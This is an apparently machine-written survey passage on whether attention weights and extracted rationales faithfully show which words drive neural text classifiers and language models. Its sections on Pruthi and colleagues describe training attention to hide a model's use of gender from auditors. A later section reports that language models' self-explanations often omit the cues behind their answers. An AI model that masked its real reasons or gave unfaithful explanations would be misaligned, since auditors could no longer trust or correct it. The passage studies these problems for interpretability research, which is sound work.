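Their other tests provide more support for attention. On two news datasets, a network with equal weights on all positions did almost as well as one with learned weights, so shuffling the weights there could not have shown much. They also built a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours, and gave it attention weights from other networks. On film reviews, it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with its own learned weights, 0.905 with the LSTM's weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to produce different weights from the LSTM's.

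The LSTM's weights therefore mark words that help to predict the label. This is close to how Haufe and colleagues prefer to define importance, as a relation between feature and label. But the LSTM may not have relied on those words.

### Erasing the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked only whether the weights show which of the vectors entering the attention layer matter, whatever those vectors contain. They set the largest weight to zero, scaled up the others so that they again summed to one, and ran the final layer. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. For networks that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts. When only one removal changed it, it was usually that of the largest weight, so attention was at least a better guide than random choice.

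They then removed vectors in order of attention until the decision changed, and compared this with removing them in order of the gradient with respect to each attention weight. A good ranking should change the decision with few removals. In every network that mixes information between neighbouring positions, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In networks that attend to single words, they often had to remove many vectors with tiny attention weights before the decision changed.

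The three papers used natural texts, where nobody knows which words a network relies on, so they could not check attention against a known answer. They compared it instead with gradients or with the effect of changing the attention weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not ground truth. Erasure has the same weakness as the deletion tests for saliency maps, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough for the prediction.

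### Attention trained to avoid the deciding words

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, did know in advance which words the network needed. In one of their tasks, a program labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female solely by the pronouns in them. Networks trained without the pronouns reached at most 73% accuracy, so a network with 100% must be using them. The researchers then added a penalty to training, with $m_i = 1$ for each forbidden word and 0 for the rest:

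$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_i a_i m_i\Big)$$

The penalty is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of attention approaches 100%. The next table gives the results for the pronoun task. The first network applies attention directly to separate word vectors.

| Network | Accuracy without pronouns | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: attention on pronouns | With penalty: accuracy | With penalty: attention on pronouns |
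|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate word vectors | 66.8% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | under 0.000001% |
| BERT, mean over heads | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |

People usually cite this experiment for the last column, which shows that a dishonest developer could hide a model's use of gender from an auditor. Pruthi and colleagues tested this on three graduate students, using networks that classify biographies as those of surgeons or other physicians. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention weights, and none when they saw the altered ones. They still rated the altered weights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Gender mattered less to these networks than pronouns did in the other task, since removing the gendered words lowered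 the LSTM's accuracy only from 96.4% to 93.3%.

The middle of the table shows ordinary attention passing a test with a known answer. Pronouns make up 7.6% of the words, and the LSTM gave them 96.8% of its attention. On artificial tasks such as copying or reversing a sequence, where each output word has exactly one correct source, the ordinary networks put 94% to 99% of the weight on the right position. So attention can mark the deciding words very well, but the same architecture can reach the same accuracy while marking none of them.

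### Articles in beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues tested attention without such a penalty, as an honest developer would train it. They randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The other words therefore gave no information about the label, either alone or combined with the articles, so the objection about suppressors that applies to dimmed or blurred photographs doesn't apply here. They trained a bidirectional LSTM with attention, and it classified over 97% of the reviews correctly.

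Articles make up 7.9% of the words and got 8.6% of the attention, so the average article had only about a tenth more weight than the average other word. In the reviews that Zhou and colleagues plotted, the articles had at most slightly more weight than their immediate neighbours, and some other words had much more. Someone looking through these weights for a shortcut would have no reason to suspect the articles.

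In a second test, only some of the articles were informative. The researchers split each review at its midpoint and chose the articles in one half according to the label, as before. For the other half, they picked "a" or "the" at random and used it for every article. Good attention should now give more weight to the informative articles than to the random ones. After seeing very different patterns in the first two networks, the researchers trained each kind of network ten more times. The table compares each group's share of the words with its share of the attention over all 11 runs.

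| Which articles carry the label | Group of words | Share of all words | Mean share of attention | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Informative articles | 7.9% | 10.3% | 2.4 |
| All | Other words | 92.1% | 89.7% | 2.4 |
| First half only | Informative articles | 4.1% | 15.9% | 25.7 |
| First half only | Uninformative articles | 3.8% | 5.9% | 4.0 |
| First half only | Other words | 92.1% | 78.2% | 24.7 |
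| Second half only | Informative articles | 3.8% | 12.0% | 8.4 |
| Second half only | Uninformative articles | 4.1% | 12.6% | 9.3 |
| Second half only | Other words | 92.1% | 75.4% | 16.7 |

When the label depended on the second half, both the informative articles and the useless ones got a share of the attention about three times their share of the words. A reader could have learned from these weights that articles matter, but not which ones.

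The spread of 25.7 points for informative articles in the first half is larger than the mean, and much of it comes from the first network. That network put its attention only on the informative articles, as a correct attribution would. The published figures are consistent with one run with over 90% on those articles and ten runs averaging about 8%. All 11 networks had over 97% accuracy, so a developer with a single network could not tell from its performance whether its attention was only on the informative articles.

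Zhou and colleagues think this settles the dispute, at least for their dataset. It shows that attention weights can fail to mark an obvious shortcut even when nobody has tried to hide it, but not that they usually fail. The pronoun test also used a bidirectional LSTM with a learned query, and its deciding words were about as common, yet they got almost all the attention. The two experiments differ in their word vectors, network size and the details of the attention formula, and it is unclear which difference matters.

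### How recurrent states spread a word's information

In a bidirectional LSTM, the vector $h_i$ that gets the weight $a_i$ can contain information from any word in the text. Suppose the network has learned to copy the label into every position, so that some direction $u$ gives the same value $c$ everywhere:

$$u\cdot h_i = c \ \text{ for all } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad u\cdot\sum_i a_i h_i = c\sum_i a_i = c$$

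If every position carries the label, the weighted average carries it too, whatever the weights are, because they always sum to one. Moving attention towards the articles would then not lower the training loss, and shuffling the weights afterwards would not hurt accuracy. Copying the label to every position would be easy in the beer reviews. When the first half is informative, the forward network only has to keep the first article it reads and carry it to every later position, and the backward network can do the same from the other end when the second half is informative.

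Pruthi and colleagues tested for this kind of transfer in the LSTM they had trained to put little attention on pronouns. When they set the remaining weights on the pronouns to zero, the LSTM still classified over 99% of biographies correctly, so the information must have reached it through other positions. The accuracy of the network with separate word vectors fell to about 50%, because it had no other way to get information from the pronouns.

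The earlier experiments fit the same explanation. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith found that decisions changed after far fewer removals when each position drew on only two neighbours on either side, and after fewer still when it drew on none. When positions drew on no neighbours, attention was about as good a guide as the gradient. Removing the recurrent layer could therefore make attention weights easier to interpret, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points in Serrano and Smith's word-level networks.

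Even without mixing, a word's contribution depends on both its attention weight and the vector that the weight multiplies. In the pronoun task, the network with separate word vectors kept its accuracy under the penalty because the pronouns' vectors became much longer. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 100 times as long contributes as much as a weight of 1. The same could have happened in the beer reviews, with the articles deciding the label despite their small weights. Zhou and colleagues do not report an erasure test that would distinguish the two explanations, but under either one, the weights are a poor measure of the articles' importance.

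### Weights that carry the label themselves

A network can also use the pattern of attention weights to pass information about the label to later layers. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example in which attention highlights the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. The later layers could then infer the label from which end of the text is highlighted, whatever the two words mean. The paper calls this a combinatorial shortcut.

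To test whether networks learn such codes, they added the same four tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to each film review. The part of the network that computes attention could use the whole review but could place weight only on the first five words and the four added tokens. Because the tokens are the same in every review, they carry no information about the label, so a good explanation would give them no weight.

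With simple summing after the attention layer, the added tokens got 68.3% of the attention in positive reviews and 93.5% in negative ones. Nearly all of that attention went to "A" in positive reviews and to "B", "C" and "D" in negative ones. The attention module had apparently computed the label from the full text and encoded it in which tokens got the attention. The encoding was much the same across ten runs, perhaps because "A" is slightly nearer to "good" than to "bad" in the word vectors. With a more complex layer after the attention, the added tokens got 17.0% of the attention in positive reviews and 85.2% in negative ones.

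This set-up almost forces the network to use a code, because it can't attend to most of the review. A network with ordinary attention has less need for one, and the experiment doesn't show how often such a network develops one. But the experiment casts some doubt on Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with the simple network. The LSTM had processed the whole review before it set the weights, so they could have helped the simple network partly by conveying the LSTM's prediction.

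Bai and colleagues suggest first training the later layers with random attention weights, which carry no information, then freezing those layers and training the attention alone. They report that this improves the explanations. But it has to be done during training, so it doesn't help with a network that has already been trained.

### Attention in language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, mix information between positions in every layer. Averaging the attention weights across their many heads is the simplest way to get one score per word.

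Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, did this for seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. For each text they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removed or replaced the rest, and measured how much of the prediction survived:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

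Here $s$ is the model's score for its original answer. If the scores are 0.78 for the full text, 0.72 for the kept tokens and 0.50 for an empty text, the kept tokens preserve 79% of the full text's gain over the empty text. That number means little alone, since any fifth of the text might do as well. Basu and Chakraborty therefore repeat the measurement with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size and report how often the explanation's tokens preserve more than the random ones. A useless explanation would have a win rate of about 50%.

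With the other tokens deleted, attention had a win rate below 50% in only 4 of 28 combinations of model and task, against 14 of 28 for gradients. So the averaged attention usually contains some information about which tokens matter. But the result can depend heavily on whether the other tokens are deleted or replaced. For Llama 3.2, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% when words from other examples filled the gaps. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%.

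The wording of the prompt also mattered. With GPT-2, attention's win rate on short film reviews ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts. Basu and Chakraborty sensibly recommend altering the text in at least two ways and trusting a result only when the methods agree. The random sets improve on older deletion tests, but the method is still a substitute for ground truth. Tokens that suffice to restore a prediction may not be the ones the model relied on in the full text, and two methods of alteration can agree and both be wrong.

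In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head, which raised the average attention on these tokens by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant improvement. The 3-billion-parameter Llama got worse, though in only two runs, and OPT-1.3B got better at short distances and worse at long ones. Inserting new commas at likely clause boundaries, however, reduced the harm to predictions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not the amount of attention they get.

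The experiment shows that more attention does not necessarily mean more useful influence. It is weaker evidence on whether the original weights were a good guide, since extra attention to a comma should not help a model that was already using the comma as much as it needed. Dangal and Shakya also checked that the attention had moved, but only at a distance of five tokens, whereas many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90.

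Dangal and Shakya also argue that the gap in recall between OPT and Llama 3.2 1B contradicts what one would expect from the models' attention, but their own figures don't support this. They gave models four invented facts and tested whether the right name ranked above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials, Llama in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10.0%. Attention fell least with distance in OPT (by 82%), more in Llama (90%) and most in GPT-2 (92%), so the model that kept the most attention also recalled the facts best. Because the three models differ in many other ways, these results neither establish nor refute a link between attention and recall.

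A more promising approach is to find out which heads matter before reading their weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, a method that removes pieces of the input, records the effect on the model's output, and learns to predict that effect from the heads' attention weights. AT2 can therefore largely discount a head that mostly attends to punctuation, whereas a plain average counts every head equally. The paper reports attributions about as good as those of methods that need far more computation.

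Because AT2 learns from removals, it may share the difficulty that deletion tests have when two passages state the same fact.

ICE, the intervention on function words and AT2 all lack planted features. Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment with planted actors' names in GPT-2 comes closest to testing attention in a language model against a known answer. It covers only one small model and one kind of shortcut, and its successful scores used the information each head copied as well as its attention weights.

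## Whether rationales contain the words that decide a prediction

A network can rely on a word that gets almost none of its attention, because the word's information can travel through other positions or through an unusually long vector. Rationale models prevent both, because their predictor cannot use a word left out of the rationale.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built their model around this idea. They wanted rationales short enough to read that would still produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. The selector and the predictor learn together from the labels, without anyone marking the important words. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, still describe this guarantee, which they call "certification of exclusion", as the design's distinctive advantage.

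Early rationale models scored well against human annotations. Lei and colleagues used beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate, and 994 reviews in which people had marked which sentences discuss which aspect. For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from the right sentences, compared with 80.6% for the words with the largest attention weights. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced reinforcement learning with continuous relaxation and reached 98.1%. These scores measure plausibility, and they are lenient because any word in the right sentence counts as correct, even a full stop.

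### Rationales on the planted articles

Zhou and colleagues tested both training methods on the beer reviews in which only the articles reveal the label. They replaced the usual penalty on length with a target, between 7% and 15%, for the share of words selected. They also dropped the penalty on scattered selections because articles are scattered. Every model classified over 97% of the reviews correctly.

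The best possible score depends on the target. Articles make up 7.9% of the words, so 1,000 words contain 79 of them. A selector that has to choose 150 words must include at least 71 others, and its precision cannot exceed $79/150 = 0.53$. With $a$ for the share of words that are informative and $s$ for the share selected,

$$\mathrm{Pr} \le \min\!\left(1, \frac{a}{s}\right), \qquad \mathrm{Re} \le \min\!\left(1, \frac{s}{a}\right)$$

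| Share of words selected | Best possible precision | Best possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 9% | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 11% | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 13% | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 15% | 0.53 | 1.00 |

A random selection would have a precision of about 0.08 in every row. All the models except one came close to the limits in the table. They did far better than attention, which had given the articles barely more than their share of the weight.

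The limits assume that the selector can take more words from some reviews than from others. Suppose one 100-word review has 4 articles, another has 12, and the target is to select 8% of the words. Taking 8 words from each review yields at most 12 articles out of 16 words, while taking 4 from the first and 12 from the second can yield 16 out of 16. Zhou and colleagues applied the target to whole batches of reviews, and their models learned to vary how many words they took from each review.

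The exception was the continuous-relaxation model with the lowest target. It consistently selected the first few words of each review, along with some of the articles. It was still accurate because all the articles in a review are the same word and the predictor needs only one of them. Its rationales satisfy the guarantee, but a reader would probably conclude that the model judges a beer by the opening of the review.

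Zhou and colleagues then used the reviews in which only the articles in one half indicate the label and the others are decoys. The targets now ranged from 3% to 9%. A perfect selector would choose only informative articles at 3%, but at 9% its precision could be at most 0.46 or 0.42, depending on which half indicated the label.

The rationales consisted almost entirely of articles, but the models selected decoys and left out informative articles, especially when trained with reinforcement learning, and precision fell well below the limit. In one review that Zhou and colleagues print, the rationale includes three decoys, all "the", and three informative articles, all "a", so a reader could not tell from it whether "the" or "a" had decided the label.

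Since accuracy stayed above 97%, the predictor must have learned to ignore the decoys. The guarantee does not rule out useless words inside the rationale. Zhou and colleagues consider a decoy more misleading than a stray noun, because a reader who has noticed that articles matter will believe that the decoy does too. They suspect that the noisy training signal of reinforcement learning causes the problem, and suggest pruning the rationales afterwards. Removing words for as long as the prediction stays the same could eliminate the decoys, but it would also remove all but one of the informative articles, since any one of them is enough for the prediction.

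### How a selector can signal the label

The guarantee holds for a fixed selection, but the selection itself depends on the whole text:

$$\hat y = \mathrm{predictor}\big(z(x)\odot x\big)$$

A word outside the rationale can therefore still change the prediction by changing the selection $z(x)$. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) give an extreme example, which they call degeneration, in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. The selector works out the label from the full text, then passes on only the first word if the label is 0 and only the last word if it is 1. The predictor can then tell the label from the word's position. The rationale is as short as possible and sufficient for the prediction, but it need not include the words the selector used to work out the label.

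A code like this would look suspicious, but a selector can hide it. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, imagine a selector that first uses a black-box classifier to decide whether a review is positive or negative, then passes on the three most positive or three most negative words to match. A person would find these rationales reasonable, although the decision came from the black box and could have depended on anything in the review. They conclude that a rationale is no more interpretable than the selector that chose it.

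In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale a "Trojan explanation" if it carries information in a way its readers would not expect. To test whether trained models produce such rationales, they trained another network to predict a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. With Lei and colleagues' method, this network predicted the decision correctly for 69.1% of IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%, and for 41.4% of news articles, where chance is 25%. On a medical dataset it did no better than chance.

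As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, these figures show that the positions contain information about the decision, but they don't show that the predictor uses it. If critics tend to put praise at the end of a review and complaints in the middle, the positions would reveal the label even when words were selected only for their meaning.

Jacovi and Goldberg's other experiment has a baseline that partly deals with this. They predicted the decision from the rationale's length and its counts of capital letters and punctuation marks, then did the same with the counts from the full text. On the film reviews, accuracy was 57.8% with the rationale and 51.2% with the full text. Selection had evidently made these trivial features slightly more informative. Zhou and colleagues did not identify any such codes in their models.

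A rationale can also mislead without a code. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a review of a film about the history of Iran, whose author is "disappointed" only that it is so short. Suppose "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, and the selector has learned to imitate rationales written by people, who would avoid giving that word as a reason. The selector may use "Iran" to predict that the review is negative, but select "disappointed" as the rationale. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would then reverse the prediction, although "Iran" is not in the rationale. Someone checking the rationale for shortcuts would miss this one, because the rationale shows a plausible reason instead of the word that decided the prediction.

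Their remedy is to reverse the order. The predictor first classifies the full text, and the selector then looks for a few words that lead the same predictor to the same answer. This removes any incentive to use a code and avoids the loss of accuracy that usually comes with rationales. On the IMDB reviews, Lei and colleagues' method made 22% more errors than a comparable model that used the full text. But reversing the order gives up the original guarantee, since the prediction can now depend on every word. The rationale shows only that the selected words would have been enough. If an X-ray contains both a stamp and an obvious tumour, the rationale might show only the tumour even if the predictor relied on the stamp.

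### Whether people can predict the selection

Zheng and colleagues also measured how often small changes to the text change the rationale. They trained one model with each method on sentences from film reviews, then replaced single nouns, verbs and adjectives with synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". People checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 left the sentiment the same. When a replacement did not change the model's prediction, it still changed the rationale in 33.5% of cases with continuous relaxation and 22.6% with reinforcement learning.

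Most of the changes in the reinforcement model affected only the replaced word, but over 70% of those in the continuous relaxation model affected different words, often five or more positions away. The continuous relaxation model was therefore less stable here, although it performed better with the decoys.

The researchers then showed graduate students who knew machine learning ten examples of a model's selections, and asked them to match rationales with sentences before and after a replacement. The students matched 45 of 80 correctly, when guessing would give about 40. An unstable rationale can still be faithful, because the predictor did receive different words each time. But if people can't anticipate which words the selector will pass on, they can't rule out that it makes the decision itself and conveys it through the words it selects.

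### Checking the words left behind

Degeneration leaves a trace, because a selector that sends a code has no need to send the evidence. Yu and colleagues therefore add a third network, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words $R^c$. They train the selector to make this network fail while the ordinary predictor succeeds with the rationale $R$. The aim is for the leftover words to leave more uncertainty about the label, by at least a margin $h$:

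$$H(Y\mid R^c) \ge H(Y\mid R) + h$$

They tried this on short passages about the appearance of beers, with rationales averaging eight words. They also tested a selector that first predicts the label and then uses that prediction to choose the words, which makes a code especially easy to learn.

| Selector | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 74.3% | 83.1% |
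| Lei and colleagues' method | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Lei and colleagues' method, with third network | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Predicts the label first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Predicts the label first, with third network | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The fourth row is the best evidence of degeneration in these experiments. The rationales predicted the label almost exactly as well as the full text, which gave 87.1%, but the selector left out more useful evidence than a random choice would have. It is hard to see how both could happen unless the selector was signalling its own prediction. Adding the third network largely fixed this, although the leftover words still predicted the label 73.6% of the time.

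In another experiment, Yu and colleagues strictly limited the length of rationales and found that Lei and colleagues' method tended to select colour words, such as "dark-brown" for a positive review and "yellow" for a negative one. Its accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for the full text. Yu and colleagues suspect that the two networks were using colours as a code, with some colours standing for positive reviews and others for negative ones. This example is less convincing, because reviewers may prefer the look of dark beers.

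The third network can also fail. Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector could pass on all the evidence and add the code to it. The leftover words would then be useless, as the test requires, and the rationale would look better than before, but the predictor could still be using only the code. Similarly, with decoys like those in the beer reviews, a third network would penalise a selector for leaving out informative articles but not for including useless ones.

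### Spurious correlations that the selector creates

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how training can go wrong when the predictor adapts to whatever words the selector chooses early on. Better words then produce worse predictions at first, because the predictor has not been trained on them, so the selector keeps its poor choice. The loss is concave in the selector's policy, which means that a mixture of two selections can be worse than either one, and training may not get from the worse selection to the better one. This could explain why the model kept choosing the opening words of the beer reviews, though Zhou and colleagues did not test for it.

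Liu and colleagues add that the selector can create a spurious correlation even when the data contain none. Suppose every review contains a full stop, half of the reviews are positive, and a barely trained selector happens to include the full stop in 55% of the positive reviews and 45% of the negative ones. Full stops are unrelated to the label in the data, but among the rationales that contain one, 55% are now positive. The predictor learns to treat a full stop as weak evidence of a positive review. The selector then gets better results by choosing full stops more often in positive reviews, which makes the evidence stronger. With $T$ for such a trivial pattern and $g$ for the selector,

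$$P(Y\mid T) = P(Y), \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(Y\mid T, g) \neq P(Y)$$

In one positive review from their experiments, the whole rationale was a single full stop.

To show that a predictor can learn from useless words, Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to choose about 10% of the text. It was not rewarded for good predictions, so its choices were essentially random. A predictor trained on these words reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, close to that of a predictor trained on the full text. When they gave the same words to the full-text predictor, it was right only about 58% of the time, so they conclude that the words contained little real sentiment.

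The 58% may be too low, since a network trained on whole reviews is likely to do badly on fragments, just as image classifiers do on photographs with most pixels missing. The 95% may reflect memorisation more than a correlation, because the predictor did much worse on new reviews. But memorisation is also a problem, because if useless words produce almost perfect training accuracy, optimising for that accuracy can't teach the selector to choose better ones.

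Their remedy uses an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker only has to pick a full stop from a negative review. Training alternates between improving the attacker $a$ and teaching the predictor $p$ to give each label a probability of one half whenever it receives the attacker's words:

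$$\min_a\, H_c\big(1-Y,\; p(a(X))\big), \qquad \min_{g,p}\, H_c\big(Y,\; p(g(X))\big) + \min_p\, H_c\big([\tfrac12,\tfrac12],\; p(a(X))\big)$$

Here $H_c$ is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. A real expression of praise should mostly survive this treatment, because it is common in positive reviews and rarer in negative ones.

The attacker succeeded very often on all three beer datasets without the remedy, but only about 50% of the time with it, which is no better than chance. However, a successful attack doesn't prove that the predictor relied on something trivial, because many reviews contain both praise and criticism, and an attacker could pick out the real criticism in a positive review.

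Liu and colleagues compared the rationales with the words people marked, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. These results are for the basic model with about 10% of the words selected.

| Dataset | F1 without attacker | F1 with attacker | Accuracy without attacker | Accuracy with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 82.9% | 86.3% |
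| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 84.7% | 86.6% |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 96.0% | 96.5% |

The improvement is consistent, although each figure comes from a single random seed. In the hotel reviews, the F1 score for service rose by almost 14 points while accuracy fell slightly, so accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a rationale. But comparing rationales with people's markings again tests plausibility.

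BA2Motifs is a better test because the correct rationale is known. It is a dataset of artificial graphs in which a small pattern of connected nodes determines the class. The basic model classified 95.2% of the graphs correctly, but only 36.5% of the nodes it selected as its rationale belonged to the pattern. Adding the attacker raised this share to 39.7% without changing the accuracy, so most of the selected nodes were still outside the pattern.

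### When a language model names the important words

People can now ask a language model which words led to its answer. Liu and colleagues found that a small Llama model asked to pick out rationales did about as well as their own method when scored against people's markings. But the model has the whole text both when it answers and when it explains, with no selector withholding any words, so nothing guarantees that the words it names are the ones that mattered. If a model says it called a tweet negative because of the word "hate", it may only be giving the reason a person would give.

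Researchers can plant a cue in the prompt that changes the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Such a cue is the closest equivalent to a planted article. Citing Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) say in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* that step-by-step reasoning often does not reflect the biases behind a model's answers.

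Doi and colleagues themselves looked for the most influential word in ordinary texts. They replaced each word $w$ in turn with a "[REDACTED]" marker and measured how far the probability of the model's answer $\hat y$ fell:

$$I(w\mid x) = p(\hat y\mid x) - p(\hat y\mid x_{-w})$$

They then asked two versions of Tulu-2, a 2023 model based on Llama 2, to name the most important word in each of 1,000 tweets. Redacting that word changed the answer 12.4% of the time for the version with 7 billion parameters and 13.4% for the one with 13 billion. Redacting the most influential word changed the answer 34.2% and 30.4% of the time, respectively.

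In roughly two thirds of the tweets, even the most influential word could not change the answer by itself, so no explanation could have passed. The low scores therefore don't mean that almost 90% of the explanations were wrong. But the words the models chose were less than half as effective as the best available word.

Doi and colleagues then trained the models on 50,000 examples in which the explanation named the most influential word. The table gives the share of explanations that passed the redaction check on new texts.

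| Task | 7 billion, before | 7 billion, after | 13 billion, before | 13 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 19.9% | 45.7% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Topic of news articles | 24.8% | 19.9% | 18.5% | 28.1% |

Training helped in five of the six cases. Training on the correct answers to the classification tasks, without explanations, made little difference or lowered the scores. The models also improved at types of explanation they had not been trained on, such as editing a sentence so that their own answer would change. But the training examples and the test both relied on redaction. Like other deletion tests, redaction can miss words the model uses when either of two words is enough for the answer.

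*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) computes one attribution for a model's answer and another for the text of its explanation, then checks whether the two rank the words of the question in a similar order. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. This method doesn't rely on what the explanation mentions. The paper applies it to two Llama 3 models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, with five explanations per question and about 428,000 in all.

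The average correlation was between 0.11 and 0.22 with LIME, and between 0.39 and 0.46 with a version of Integrated Gradients. Explanations of the same answer varied a lot. For the larger model on one set of questions, the average correlation with LIME was 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best. Explanations of correct answers were no more consistent than explanations of wrong ones.

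It is unclear how much of the gap reflects a flaw in the models. LIME's scores are noisy when it runs on only 500 altered copies of a long prompt, and noise lowers a correlation even if the explanation is perfect. An explanation is also longer than an answer, and the model has to use more of the question to write it.

Admoni and colleagues trained the models to prefer the more consistent explanations. This improved consistency, including on questions from other datasets, and the answers were as accurate as before. But gains measured with one attribution method, LIME or Integrated Gradients, did not reliably carry over to the other.

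## Whether attributions reveal artefacts that nobody has named in advance

In a test with a planted feature, the researcher knows which images contain the artefact, where it is and which class it indicates. Computing Attr% requires this knowledge, because someone has to specify which pixels count as correct. A developer looking for an unknown artefact has to notice it using only the network and its maps.

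The developer also has to open the right map. If a share $q$ of the images contain the artefact, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen maps include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

About a fifth of the horse photographs had the copyright tag, so ten maps of horses would have an 89% chance of including at least one tagged photograph. The actors' names that researchers planted in film reviews for GPT-2 were in only 0.3% of the training texts, so 100 maps would have a 26% chance of including at least one text with a planted name.

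### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, designed their experiments around this difference. They trained networks to estimate a child's age group from an X-ray of the hand, to grade arthritis from an X-ray of the knee, and to name the breed of a dog. In each task, they added an artefact (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class, such as the hands of children just before puberty.

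To check that a network relied on the artefact, they took images without it that the network did not assign to the artefact's class $j$, then added the artefact. The spurious score is the share of these images that the network now assigned to $j$:

$$\mathrm{SC}_j = P\big(\hat y(x \text{ with artefact}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

A network counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every artefact and every class. A high score shows that the tag can override the rest of the image, but the network may still use the bones, since they also predicted the label during training. Training with random labels would have ruled this out. A faithful map of a tagged hand might therefore mark some bone as well as the tag.

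Three measures use the similarity index SSIM to compare maps. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

- The known-signal measure compares the spurious network's map of an image containing the artefact with an ideal map that marks only the artefact. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure represents the developer who doesn't know the artefact and sees only images without it. It compares the spurious network's maps of these images with the normal network's. A high value is bad, because nothing in the maps would alert the developer.
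- The false alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of images that do contain the artefact. A high value is bad here too, since the normal network doesn't use the artefact. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map.

These are the results for hand X-rays.

| Measure | Artefact | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
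| Known signal | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| False alarm, against ideal map | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

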